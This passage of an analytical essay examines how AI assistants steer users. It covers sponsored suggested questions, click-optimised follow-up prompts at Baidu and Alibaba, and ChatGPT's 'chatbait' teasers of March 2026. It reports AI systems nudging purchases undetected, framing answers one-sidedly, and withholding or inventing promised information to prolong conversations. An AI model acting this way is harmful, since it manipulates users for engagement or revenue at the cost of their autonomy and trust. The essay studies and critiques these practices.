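At the end, participants could swap their book for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between conditions, so the persuaded readers valued their choice about as much as the others. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again, the share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each persuasion condition.

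The experiment shows that wording affected choices far more than order did, at least for cheap books in a single session. It does not show that framing is stronger than redirection, because putting a book first in a row of five hardly changes what the reader can do next when the other four are a swipe away. A fair comparison would keep the neutral descriptions and either give only the sponsored book a button to choose it at once or make readers search again to reach the others.

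It is unclear whether the order of results belongs with redirection. Qiu and Mei count ranking parameters among the nudges an agent can use to redirect someone, but their table of an agent's pipeline lists the ordering of results within a chosen tool under framing. The experiment's three main outcomes (the book chosen, whether the reader kept it, and whether they spotted the bias) also leave out the steps in between. A persuasive chatbot may have led people to stop searching sooner, in which case its words would have changed their next step.

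Research on nudges also doesn't settle whether redirection or framing is stronger. A large meta-analysis found that changing the structure of the options worked better than changing the information about them. In a reply, *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) argued that correcting for publication bias, the tendency for successful experiments to be published more often, leaves no evidence that nudges work.

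### Chatbot summaries of reviews

A smaller study is a cleaner example of framing, because only the text varied. In UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or chatbot summaries of those reviews. People who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for the original reviews. Both groups had the same next step, deciding whether to buy.

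*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind this account, reports a 32% higher likelihood of buying, but the gap is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 62%. The result is also less general than it sounds, because the researchers chose examples in which the summary had drastically changed the review's tone, and nobody spent any money.

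Across all the models tested, the summary's sentiment differed from the original's in 26.42% of cases, and the change did not always help the seller. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), found that the most common change in Amazon reviews was from positive to neutral, which would probably lower sales. So the 84% shows how much framing can matter when it strongly favours the product, but not the effect of an average summary.

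Nobody paid for the slant in these summaries, and newer models also frame without a sponsor. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 contested questions and forced each model to pick a side. They then asked each question again as a hypothetical from a user who leaned one way. When the user leaned against the model's side, the reply criticised the user's position one-sidedly 46% of the time, compared with 16% when the user leaned the same way. Of all the critical replies, 85% gave no sign that the model had a view of its own. The experiment demonstrates framing, but it did not measure what readers do afterwards.

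### Hard cases

In some conversations, a chatbot frames a choice first and redirects the user afterwards. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a user who wants to spend a weekend somewhere nearby. The chatbot dwells on the unpredictable weather and mentions sunnier places a short flight away, which is framing. Once the user is interested, it sends them to an affiliated travel agent, which is redirection. The paper's experiment tested only persuasion. About 36% of participants would have chosen the other of two products if the chatbot had pushed that one instead, and 39% did not notice the push. Framing and redirection are easy to tell apart in the weekend example because one follows the other, but this is harder when a single feature does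 both.

A suggested question can redirect users and also presuppose a claim. In *Amazon is Testing Sponsored Ads in Rufus*, Uzunoglu reports sponsored prompts such as "Why choose [brand]'s [product type]?" Clicking one takes the shopper to a new context, so the prompt redirects. But the question also assumes that there are reasons to choose the brand, and shoppers read it whether or not they click. The chatbot then receives the same wording and may answer as if the premise were true.

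To separate these effects, an experimenter could show some shoppers no question, some a neutral question and some the loaded one, all in the same place. The difference between no question and the neutral question is mostly redirection, while the difference between the neutral and loaded questions comes from the wording, including any extra clicks it attracts. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) has a five-level scale for this, from "Is it true that…?" to a demand for text that presents the claim as undeniable fact.

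The effect on the chatbot must be tested separately. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) asks a model the same question each time but adds a sentence in which the user says they are sure of the answer. Half the time, the sentence asserts the opposite answer. If the model's answer changes to match the sentence, the premise has influenced it. The same method would work on a sponsored question, without any shoppers taking part.

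If the Lisbon answer describes three hotels equally well but links to only two, the user knows as much about the third as about the others but has to look it up. This is redirection by added effort. If the answer leaves out the third hotel, the user may never learn that it exists. That omission is framing, but it also removes a path to the hotel. The two effects can be separated by restoring the hotel's name first and its link second. Any choices of the hotel that return with the name alone had been lost because of missing information, and any that return only with the link had been lost because of effort.

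Removing a link to a source is harder to classify as framing or redirection. It takes away a way out of the chat, but it can also make a claim less credible, because a link signals support even to readers who never open it. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025) describes an experiment that could help to separate these effects. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of five interfaces for presenting a chatbot's sources and had them write a short essay on a controversial topic after at least four turns of conversation. They asked about attitudes to the topic before and after, and about the chatbot's credibility afterwards. If an interface changes what people open but not what they believe, its effect is closer to redirection.

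**Retrieved documents.** Many assistants search for documents and write their answer from what they find, which is known as retrieval-augmented generation. An advertiser could pay to have its documents rank higher in that search. Qiu and Mei write this as:

P(x|u,q,s) = Σ P(x|u,D,q) P(D|q,s)

Here q is the user's query, D is the set of documents the system retrieves, and s is the scoring rule, which includes the advertiser's bid. Suppose D includes a booking service's page 20% of the time without payment and 60% of the time with it. Suppose also that users book 15% of the time when D includes the page and 7% of the time when it doesn't. The payment raises the chance of a booking from 8.6% to 11.8%.

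Qiu and Mei class biased retrieval mainly as framing, since the documents determine what the answer says. They add that it can also redirect, because the documents and the query together form the effective next context, c′ = (D, q). This stretches the term "redirection" somewhat, since the user hasn't taken any step when the system retrieves documents, and (D, q) describes the model's input. For someone reading the answer, biased retrieval becomes redirection only if it also changes what they can do next, for example because the answer links only to the retrieved pages. For an agent that acts on the documents itself, retrieving them is already part of choosing the next step.

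The formula gives the increase of 0.032 but doesn't show how much of it comes from the words and how much from the links. A company could separate the two by showing some users text based on the paid set with links from the unpaid set, and showing other users the reverse. Outsiders can rarely run this test because they usually have no access to the index or the ranking scores.

### Is the difference only one of degree?

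One could object that these cases are not exceptions, because every step carries information and every piece of information affects the next step. A button suggests that the service behind it is worth using, and a sentence praising the service leads people to use it. On this view, framing and redirection are two ends of a scale, and the boundary between them is arbitrary.

Research on defaults gives the objection some support. *Framing the Default* lists three explanations for why people stick with a pre-selected option: it saves effort, it looks like a recommendation, or it preserves the current state of affairs. Only the second explanation concerns information that people take from the default. *Nudging to donate organs* describes experiments by McKenzie and colleagues in which most participants thought that policymakers recommended the default on organ donation. In another scenario, this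 impression partly explained their choices. *The joint effect of framing and defaults on choice behavior* likewise found that a default's influence depended on people's beliefs about why it was selected.

This means that one button can frame and redirect, but the two effects are still different and one can measure them separately. Suppose the Lisbon page says that it picked the service at random from ten similar ones. The button is as easy to press as before, but it no longer looks like a recommendation. If 30% of users now open the service, compared with 20% without a button and 40% with the unexplained one, then about half of the extra visits came from the apparent recommendation and half from convenience. (The numbers are invented, and the notice might have effects of its own, for instance by making the page seem careless.)

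Some cases are almost entirely redirection or almost entirely framing. An agent that searches only one travel site, out of the user's sight, redirects them without giving them any message about that choice. A review summary can change someone's mind without moving any buttons. These problems need different fixes. Rewriting the summary would correct the framing, but rewording the agent's answer would not put the other travel sites back into the search.

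The objection does rule out classifying every feature as either redirection or framing. A button that reads "Book before June sells out" combines the two, and how much of each it contains depends on which plainer button one compares it with.

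## Suggested questions and how they are chosen

Suppose the Lisbon answer has three buttons below it: "Which neighbourhood is quietest at night?", "How do I get into town from the airport?" and "Find me a hotel in Alfama for under €120". The hotel question leads towards a booking and the others lead to more reading, so whoever chooses the questions can change how many users reach a booking page.

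A language model writes the suggested questions anew in each conversation, and its training determines what kinds of questions it tends to suggest. The Chinese search company Baidu and online retailer Alibaba have published detailed accounts of how they train their models. *From Prompting to Alignment* (Min, Huang and colleagues, April 2025) describes Baidu's system. *CTR-Guided Generative Query Suggestion in Conversational Search*, by much the same team, describes a refined version from that July. CTR stands for click-through rate, the share of times people click an item when they see it.

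### From conversation to button

The model behind Baidu's buttons receives the user's current question, the assistant's answer, the earlier conversation and a user profile with details such as age and interests. It also receives a list of questions that other people asked immediately after a similar question. In an example from the July paper, a 35-year-old interested in fitness asks how intermittent fasting affects metabolism. The model suggests asking whether fasting improves insulin sensitivity, which methods suit beginners and how to preserve muscle.

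The list of other people's questions comes from search logs. Baidu counts how often one question follows another in the same session. If a question is too rare to have a record, the system looks up questions with a similar meaning. Of all the inputs, this list comes closest to showing what people do when nobody prompts them. When Min and colleagues removed it in April, the predicted click-through rate fell noticeably.

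In the simplest pipeline, the language model writes many candidates, a second model scores them, and the interface shows the best three. Baidu and Alibaba instead use the scores beforehand to train the language model until it writes high-scoring questions, and users then see whatever it writes. This saves time and money. Alibaba's trained model produces its suggestions in about 0.7 seconds without using the scoring model.

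Baidu's interface shows three follow-up questions after each answer, and users click one or ignore them. The company logs these responses and has to retrain its suggestion model on them regularly because people's interests change. It also adds some randomness to the live suggestions. Otherwise the log would contain no clicks on kinds of question the current model never proposes, and the next version couldn't learn whether people like them.

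### Training on clicks

Baidu first trains its language model to suggest follow-up questions using about 500 examples that people annotated. Min and colleagues then tried training it directly on clicks, treating lists of suggestions that got a click as good and the others as bad. They tried three training methods, and the predicted click-through rate of the follow-up questions fell slightly with each. They attribute this to noise in the click data. The same person might click a question one day and ignore it the next, so a single click is weak evidence of how good the question is.

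The solution has three steps. The first is to train a small language model to predict clicks, using 14 days of logs in which each displayed question is labelled as clicked or not clicked. The model estimates the chance that a user will click a suggested question, given the user's own question and the suggestions listed above it. The best version for follow-up questions is moderately accurate. When given a clicked and an unclicked suggestion picked at random from the logs, it scores the clicked one higher about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

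These estimates then have to become a score for the entire list. If the three questions have click chances of 5%, 4% and 3%, and clicks are independent of each other, the chance of at least one click is:

1 − 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.97 = 0.115

When users can choose only one item, the April system adds the chances instead, which gives 0.12. Paranjape and colleagues faced the same choice with Wikipedia links.

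The second step is to build pairs of better and worse suggestions. For each of 10,000 logged queries, the language model writes many different lists, and the click predictor scores them. Each pair consists of a high-scoring list and a low-scoring list for the same query.

The final step trains the language model on these pairs with a method called Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which minimises this quantity:

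−log σ( β [ log(π(better)/π₀(better)) − log(π(worse)/π₀(worse)) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model now writes a given list, π₀ is that probability before this training, σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how cautiously the model moves away from its starting point. At the start, both ratios are 1, so the bracket is 0, σ is 0.5 and the whole quantity is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the better list and halves that of the worse one, then with β set to 1, σ rises to 0.8 and the quantity falls to 0.22. The model thus learns to write more lists like the better one and fewer like the worse one. It then writes new lists, the predictor scores them, and the cycle repeats until the scores stop improving much.

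### Predicted and live results

Baidu tested the result on live users for seven days. The comparison group saw suggestions from the same language model before any click training.

| Suggestions | Number shown | Predicted rise in click-through | Live rise in click-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up questions | 3 | 120% | 63% |
| Ways to revise a piece of creative writing | about 8 | 56% | 24% |
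| Hint in the search box | 1 | 78% | 42% |

The live gains were large, but the predicted gains were roughly twice as large. Min and colleagues explain that the predictor had learned from clicks on the old model's suggestions, so it was poor at judging lists with far higher click rates. Selecting the highest-scoring lists probably makes this worse, since a list can score well simply because the predictor overrates it.

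The July system partly corrects for this by reweighting the old clicks when it retrains the predictor. Clicks on a list count for more if the new model is more likely than the old one to write that list. For follow-up questions, retraining this way over several rounds raised the improvement in click-through from 63% to about 70%, while a fixed predictor reached only 64%.

Min and colleagues report final gains of 70% for follow-up questions and 31% for creative writing in July, but they don't make clear whether these come from live users or from the predictor. Although the paper mentions live experiments, the figures are probably predictions, because it gives the same measure for many training settings and testing them all on live users would have been a lot of work. The April results are better evidence of what users did.

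Even the live figures don't show how many people the suggestions influenced, because Baidu keeps the actual click-through rates secret. A 63% increase could mean a rise from 2% to 3.3% or from 20% to 32.6%. By the bound given earlier, the largest possible effect on any later outcome would be about ten times greater in the second case. Both groups also saw suggestions, so the test compares two sets of suggestions and doesn't measure the effect of showing any at all.

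### Why a click is a poor measure of usefulness

A user clicks a suggested question before seeing its answer, so the click can show that the question was appealing but not that the answer was good. If the Lisbon page offered "What do most tourists get wrong about Lisbon?", plenty of people might click out of curiosity and learn nothing they could use on their trip. In the formula, training on clicks increases P(c′|u,c) for the contexts behind the buttons without taking into account what happens once the user gets there.

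The absence of a click is just as hard to interpret. A user who left satisfied looks the same in the log as one who gave up in annoyance. Clicks also overstate effects, partly because a click counts as a full success even if the user was about to type that question anyway. Min and colleagues acknowledge that people may click a question because of its position in the list, and that their correction for this may be incomplete.

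Training for clicks also has side effects. In the April experiments, high-scoring lists often contained nearly identical questions, because the questions people click tend to resemble each other. The predictor also gave longer questions higher scores, so suggestions could get longer with every round. The team had to use a larger language model to filter out the duplicates, and had to pair lists of similar length.

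The July paper measures the loss of variety. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated each suggestion on whether it differed from the user's question, the answer and the other suggestions. The average diversity score for follow-up questions was 86 out of 100 before click training and 66 after it. When Min and colleagues added a second set of pairs, in which the two lists had similar predicted clicks but one was more varied, the score returned to 86. Removing this second set lowered the click-through rate slightly, so at least at Baidu, training for variety as well as clicks did not reduce clicks.

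Clicks do contain some information about quality, though. In the same experiments, the relevance of the follow-up questions to what the user had asked rose from 81 to 95 out of 100, and human raters in April also found click-trained questions more closely related. People mostly click on questions related to their own, so a click-trained system would not produce only bait. But a question can be closely related and still not be worth asking, and neither paper measured whether users were better off after clicking.

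### Alibaba's alternative to clicks

A newly launched assistant has another problem with click training, which is that it has hardly any clicks. Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Over Clicks*, describe how Alibaba's international shopping business dealt with this. Their system, QualEQS, trains a small language model to write questions that another language model rates highly. It does learn from clicks at the beginning, when it imitates lists in which a shopper clicked at least one question. After that, each suggestion receives this score:

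reward = answerability × factuality × information gain

A question is answerable if a real shopper might ask it and the assistant can handle it. A question about tomorrow's weather fails, and so does one written from the assistant's side, such as "What type of product do you want to buy?" A question is factual if it has no false or impossible premise, such as an iPhone 15 priced at one Philippine peso. It has information gain if it adds a detail, such as a feature, a brand or a specific budget, to what the shopper has already said.

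Because the system multiplies the scores, high scores on some tests can't make up for failing another. Suppose each score runs from 0 to 1. The one-peso iPhone question might get 1 for answerability, 0 for factuality and 1 for information gain. Those scores average 0.67, but the reward is their product, which is 0. The reward for a whole list is the average of its questions' rewards, and it is lower if the output isn't in the right format.

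The system then looks for conversations it handles badly, again without using clicks. It writes several suggestions for the same conversation and calculates the variance of their rewards. Rewards of 1, 1 and 0 have a variance of 0.22, whereas three equal rewards have a variance of 0. A high variance suggests that the model can write a good question but doesn't do so reliably, so Sun and colleagues use these conversations for further training. Performance levelled off after three rounds.

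For 86% of the 500 shopping queries in a test set, every suggestion passed all three tests, compared with 37% for the untrained model and 51% for the version trained only to imitate clicked lists. Another of Alibaba's language models judged the suggestions, and its judgments matched those of human annotators about 90% of the time.

The reward for information gain encourages the model to name a brand the shopper hasn't mentioned, a consequence that Sun and colleagues don't discuss. In their instructions to the judge, a shopper writes "I want to buy a router". Asking the assistant to recommend a router fails because it adds nothing. A good suggestion asks for Xiaomi routers under 2,500 pesos that support Wi-Fi 6, though the shopper specified none of these details. They may well help someone who doesn't know what to look for, but none of the three tests checks which brand the model names, so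 a list of only brands that had paid to be included could pass as easily as an impartial one.

### Can suggestions change what people buy?

Baidu's papers stop at the click. Sun and colleagues also report purchases, which makes theirs the more interesting experiment for the study of redirection. They compared QualEQS on live traffic with a version that had used reinforcement learning (training by reward) but not the extra rounds on difficult conversations. QualEQS led to:

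- 6.81% more interactions in the chat, counting every message or reply
- 6.24% more buyers
- 8.47% more orders
- 12.81% higher total sales value

The four figures are related, because more buyers normally place more orders and more orders bring in more money, but their effects can be separated. The number of orders rose more than the number of buyers, so the average buyer placed about 2% more orders (1.0847 ÷ 1.0624 = 1.021). The average order was worth about 4% more (1.1281 ÷ 1.0847 = 1.040). If the figures are right, about half of the extra sales came from additional buyers and the rest from people buying more often or spending more per order.

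Both groups talked to a shopping assistant and saw suggested questions. As far as the description shows, the only difference was how the model that wrote the questions was trained. The experiment is therefore evidence that changing the suggestions alone can change purchases. The effect probably combines redirection and framing, because shoppers also read about products, features and prices in questions they don't click.

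Sun and colleagues give no sample size, duration or margin of error for the live test, although they report margins for the tests on stored queries. Without these numbers, it is hard to judge how strong the evidence is. By a rough calculation, if each group had 500 buyers and people's purchases were independent of each other, two groups with identical suggestions would typically differ by about 6% through chance alone. With about 2,000 buyers in each group, a difference of 6.24% would just reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. A test of total sales value would need even more buyers, because a few expensive orders can change the total.

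Alibaba may well have had far more buyers than that, but QualEQS was built because a new assistant has little traffic, so a large sample can't be assumed. The measure of chat interactions also compares raw totals, so a group with 1% more people would show a gain of about 1% from its size alone. If the purchase figures use the same method, they have the same problem.

The paper also claims that quality scores predict how well suggestions will do with real users. The live evidence is thin, because it covers only three versions of the system, which ranked in the same order on both measures. The version in the purchase comparison had apparently also trained on quality scores, so the extra sales don't show that a quality reward works better than a click reward. Higher sales also don't show that shoppers were better off. Some may have found a suitable product sooner, while others may have bought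 things they wouldn't otherwise have wanted. Return rates or a survey a few weeks later would help distinguish these cases.

### Selling the question

If suggestions can change purchases, companies will pay to influence them. A system like Baidu's would need only a small change to take revenue into account. The July version scores a list by adding up the predicted click rates of its questions. A company could first multiply each rate by the money it earns from a click. A question that 3% of users click and that earns 31 cents per click would then score higher than one that 10% click but that earns nothing. This example is hypothetical, and Min and colleagues don't describe anything like it, but a platform could favour profitable questions this way without writing any advertisements.

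Perplexity chose the more visible route by labelling its sponsored follow-up questions. It had said that 40% of its users click related questions, but this is a share of users, so it doesn't show advertisers how often a suggestion gets clicked. Someone who sees 50 lists of questions and clicks once is counted in the 40%, but has clicked on only 2% of the lists. The figure also covered ordinary suggestions, and people may be warier of a question marked "sponsored". Perplexity's reported reason for phasing out ads was users' trust, not a lack of clicks.

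Amazon's sponsored prompts are a more developed business. Amazon's software writes the questions from product pages, brand pages and campaign data. According to PPC Land, a trade publication, advertisers can't bid separately for the prompts. The price of a click depends on the bids they have already made for their ordinary ads. Prompts were free during the test phase, but advertisers who did nothing started paying for them when charging began on 25 March 2026.

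This is a default in the sense discussed earlier, but here it steers the advertisers. They can pause any prompt, but Amazon Ads says the control panel lists a prompt only after it has been clicked. An advertiser who relies on that list therefore can't reject a question before a shopper clicks it. Afterwards, the advertiser can see the question's wording and the sales that followed. EMARKETER says advertisers don't get the full conversation, however, so they can't check what Amazon's assistant told the shopper about their product.

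Amazon seems to have earned little from prompts at first. EMARKETER puts the price of a prompt click at around 31 cents, compared with 50 to 70 cents for other Amazon ads. At those prices, the seller with 88 prompt clicks out of 500,000 Amazon ad clicks would have paid about $27 for the prompts and at least $250,000 for its other ads. EMARKETER also points out that the prompts name a particular brand, so they tend to reach shoppers who have already made up their minds. If so, the prompts redirect fewer shoppers than click on them. The same article advises advertisers to study the prompts for clues about what shoppers ask and how the assistant ranks products.

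### After Rufus

The 88 clicks date from when the prompts opened a chatbot called Rufus. In May 2026 Amazon merged Rufus with Alexa+ to create Alexa for Shopping. According to Amazon Ads' *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026), the prompts now open a conversation with the new assistant. Ordinary sponsored ads can also appear in these conversations, and existing campaigns are again eligible automatically.

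The merger allowed prompts to reach more people and affect more steps of a purchase. Rufus had over 300 million users in 2025. *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's figure of more than 400 million users in a year for Alexa for Shopping, which presumably includes people who used it under its old name. The assistant can also compare products, fill a shopping cart and complete the purchase, so clicking a prompt starts a conversation that can end in an order, whereas an ordinary ad usually leads to a product page.

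Amazon also says that adding prompts to a Sponsored Brands ad, a format that promotes a brand and not just one product, leads to 6% more conversions (usually purchases), but it doesn't explain how it got this figure. Unless Amazon assigned the prompts at random, the difference might arise because the ads with prompts featured better-known products or reached shoppers who were closer to buying. One can't conclude much from the figure's similarity to Alibaba's 6.24% increase in buyers, because Alibaba compared two sets of suggestions and Amazon seems to have compared prompts with none.

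In November Amazon began letting some American customers shop by text message. Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon's Alexa for Shopping takes orders by text, invite-only for now* that the company hasn't said whether ads will appear there. A text message has room for only a few products or questions, so a sponsored one would take up a larger share of what the shopper sees than it does on a page of search results.

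### Other assistants

Amazon's rival Walmart has also announced plans to put ads in its shopping assistant, Sparky, according to Digiday's *Walmart Connect takes a play out of the Amazon playbook*. EMARKETER's *Walmart bets on agentic AI with advertising assistant, Sparky ads* mentions sponsored prompts among the formats advertisers can try. PPC Land dates Walmart's wider AI advertising announcement to 6 January 2026, before Amazon started charging for its prompts.

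Google has a conversational search service, AI Mode, and also shows AI-written summaries above its normal search results. *Google AI Overviews Follow Up Query Carousel* (Schwartz, 2026) describes a row of links in those summaries that run follow-up queries in AI Mode, which Schwartz says is rare to see. These links aren't ads, but they take people from a page of search results into a conversation, where Google does show ads.

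Since the autumn, those ads have also appeared later in conversations. Sood reports in *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (2026) that Google has introduced sponsored results for follow-up questions in the United States and promised to label them clearly. In *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question* (2026), Rijo describes a conversation on 6 November in which rows of sponsored phones and phone cases appeared after two of the questions.

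Google is selling the space around the answer here, not the question that leads to it. But if an ad can appear under every answer, each additional question creates another chance to show one, so a suggested question can earn money even if no advertiser had any say in it. This gives Google a financial reason to suggest questions that people will click, particularly questions about things they buy. Whether this influences the suggestions is unknown. Advertisers would have trouble finding out, because Google doesn't tell them how their ads perform at each turn of the conversation, and those in the United States can't opt out of the follow-up placements.

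## Closing offers that prolong a conversation

A closing offer prompts the user to send another message, without a button. If the Lisbon tips end with "Shall I turn this into a day-by-day plan?", the easiest way to continue is to type "yes". Without the offer, the user would have to think of a request and write it, or decide they know enough and leave. In the formula, the offer adds a next context, "accepts the plan", and moves users to it from the other contexts.

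Small inconveniences seem to affect whether people continue. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) analyses 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, a website where visitors compare AI models. About 23% of first answers led to a second question. When the first answer took about 2.7 times as long as its length would predict, that share fell by about 2 percentage points. The delay had no clear effect on whether visitors came back within a week. This is only indirect evidence about closing offers, because waiting is different from typing and these visitors knew they were testing models.

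An offer can redirect users without prolonging the conversation. Someone who was about to ask about trams may instead accept the assistant's offer of a plan, in which case the assistant has chosen the topic.

### Offers, questions and teasers

The plan is a plain offer because it proposes work the assistant hasn't done and the user may not want. "Are you travelling with children?" is a clarifying question, which asks for something the assistant doesn't know and could use to improve its answer. In a teaser, the assistant holds back, or pretends to hold back, something it could have written straight away, as in "There's one mistake almost everyone makes when booking in Lisbon. Want to know what it is?"

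*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour in AI systems, has a similar category called "cliffhangers", which includes "deliberately withholding information that could be given at once". It also looks for unfinished threads that give users a reason to return, such as "Remind me to tell you about…", and for invitations to come back that aren't tied to a concrete task. Its overall definition is wider, covering any tactic that extends the conversation beyond what the user asked for. A strict reading could include the day-by-day plan.

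It can be hard to tell an offer from a teaser. An assistant that offers to name the quietest street in Alfama could have named it in fewer words than the offer took. But an answer that included everything a reader might want would be far too long, so some material has to wait for a follow-up. A fair test seems to be whether including the information would burden the reader more than having to ask for it. This would justify offering a full itinerary, but not the name of a street.

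### How often ChatGPT users follow suggestions

The best record of these exchanges in everyday use comes from chat histories donated by users. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), 300 people in the United States and four European countries requested their data from OpenAI under European data protection law and passed it on. The histories contain about 825,000 turns, each a user's message and ChatGPT's reply. Every participant had at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, so the sample leaves out casual users.

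Karnam and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the turns. They gave it ChatGPT's message, the user's reply, and a statement that the user had accepted the proposed follow-up or supplied the requested information. A turn counted as successful steering if the exchange supported the statement, and as a failed attempt if the exchange contradicted it. A third label covered turns in which ChatGPT had not tried to steer.

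ChatGPT made a suggestion that users followed in 18.3% of turns and one they didn't follow in 24.6%. It made no suggestion in the other 57.1%. Users therefore followed a suggestion in about 43% of the turns that contained one. The share of conversations with at least one followed suggestion rose from about 11% before the release of GPT-4o in May 2024 to almost 50% afterwards.

GPT-4o's steering labels were right only 75% of the time on a sample of 262 turns. The definition of steering also covers any follow-up question or request for information at the end of a reply. If ChatGPT asks which programming language someone is using and they answer "Python", the turn counts as successful steering, just as it would if they had accepted a teaser. The figures therefore can't show how much of the increase came from offers users didn't need.

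More importantly, following a suggestion, like clicking, doesn't necessarily mean the user changed course. Without the closing offer, the Lisbon users divide as before, with 20% opening the booking service, 50% asking something else and 30% leaving. Suppose that with the offer, 25% say yes to the plan, 35% ask a question of their own, 15% open the booking service and 25% leave. A quarter of users followed the suggestion, but the share who stayed in the conversation rose by only 10 points, from 50% to 60%. The other 15% of users who accepted the plan would have kept chatting anyway, and some of them may have been about to ask for one.

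The donated histories contain no such comparison. They also contain little evidence about users who leave, because someone who closes the window after an offer writes no reply for GPT-4o to label. Karnam and colleagues had to exclude single-turn conversations for this reason, which removes many of the cases where a user left after an offer. The 43% is therefore probably too high as an estimate of how often users accept an offer.

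Conversations in which users followed a suggestion were also longer, and Karnam and colleagues take this as a sign that steering deepens conversations. That may be true, but longer conversations also give users more chances to follow a suggestion. If users had an independent 10% chance of following one on each turn, 27% of three-turn conversations would include at least one followed suggestion, compared with 65% of ten-turn conversations. This effect could also explain part of the rise after GPT-4o if conversations got longer for other reasons. By then, people were also using ChatGPT for different things, with more role-play and health questions and less programming.

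Still, a rise from 11% to almost 50% is large, and ChatGPT's behaviour probably contributed to it. Conversations in which users treated ChatGPT as a companion were the most likely to contain a followed suggestion (42.3%, compared with 25.3% of those in which it acted as an adviser).

### The teasers of March 2026

In early March 2026, ChatGPT users began to complain about a more blatant kind of ending. MediaCat UK's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* describes a Reddit discussion of 7 March in which someone had asked ChatGPT about the wolf cut, a shaggy 1970s hairstyle. The answer ended by mentioning "one very specific mistake stylists make with wolf cuts" without saying what the mistake was. ChatGPT offered another user a "life changing hack" that would take three minutes. Some users who accepted such offers said that the promised information never came or didn't exist. Within two days, users had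 posted several guides to instructing ChatGPT to stop.

OpenAI did not respond to MediaCat UK's request for comment, but on 16 March it announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant, then ChatGPT's most-used model, that "reduces teaser-style phrasing" (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). The examples include "You'll never believe…" and "If you want…". Many plain offers also begin with "If you want", so the update may have reduced those too.

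The closing hooks may have come from a new model. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) introduced the model on 3 March, four days before the Reddit discussion, and promised fewer "unnecessary dead ends" in conversation. A model that avoids dead ends might well finish every answer with a hook, but OpenAI may only have meant unhelpful refusals, since the announcement lists dead ends alongside caveats and overly declarative phrasing. MediaCat UK instead points to GPT-5.4, released on 5 March.

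### System prompt or training?

The teasers have two main possible explanations. OpenAI may have changed ChatGPT's system prompt, the hidden instructions a company places before every conversation. Or the models may have learned the habit in training, for example because testers tended to continue the conversation after a teaser and the training rewarded that.

*Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon* argues that teasers probably come from system prompts. The researcher asked several GPT-5 models "How can I rake my yard?", a question that had often produced teasers on the ChatGPT website. Without a system prompt, none of 450 runs ended in a teaser. Nor did any of 864 runs on a varied set of questions put to eight models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A language model used to classify the answers flagged three as teasers, but the researcher read them and overruled it.

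Plain offers were a different matter:

| Model | Runs | Ended with a plain offer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95 | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 135 | 6.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67 | 16.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42 | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33 | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 126 | 19.0% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 165 | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 201 | 70.6% |

None of the 450 runs of the yard question produced a teaser, so the true rate was probably below 0.7% when averaged over the models tested. The evidence for single models is weaker. Claude Opus 4.6 was run only 33 times, so it could produce teasers 8% of the time and still have a reasonable chance of showing none.

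The researcher also noticed that the teasers seemed to appear in several ChatGPT models at the same time, and later to disappear from all of them together. The yard question still produced one on 16 March but not on 17 March. A company can change a shared prompt overnight, but several separately trained models would be unlikely to pick up the same habit in the same week.

The researcher didn't have ChatGPT's system prompt from early March, so couldn't compare the same model with and without it. GPT-5.4 mini reached ChatGPT on 18 March, two days after OpenAI's fix, so the larger set of runs probably took place around then or later. If the fix changed the model itself, the researcher may also have tested a version of GPT-5.3 Chat that OpenAI had already repaired.

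The release notes don't make clear whether the March update changed the model itself or only ChatGPT. OpenAI labelled a January change to GPT-5.2 Instant a "Personality System Prompt Update", and the March entry has no such label, which is slight evidence that the model changed. But the notes for some other updates mention both ChatGPT and the API, which developers use to access the models directly. The March entry doesn't mention the API, which slightly suggests that the change was limited to ChatGPT.

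A system prompt seems more likely to have triggered the teasers, but training must explain the plain offers, because GPT-5.4 mini made one in 71% of its answers without any hidden instructions. The two causes can work together, so an instruction to keep conversations flowing might produce a polite offer from one model and a cliffhanger from another, depending on their training. The researcher also allows that some property acquired in training may have made the teasers easy to set off by accident.

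An alleged leak from August 2025 suggests that OpenAI had earlier used a system prompt for the opposite purpose. According to Dataconomy (2025), the supposed instructions for GPT-5 banned phrases such as "would you like me to" and "if you want, I can". TechBriefly (2025) also quotes instructions to ask at most one clarifying question, "at the start, not at the end", and to carry out an obvious next step without asking. Nobody has shown that the text is genuine. If it is, OpenAI was using the prompt to suppress a tendency the model already had, and a small edit to such a prompt could allow that tendency to return.

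### Later models

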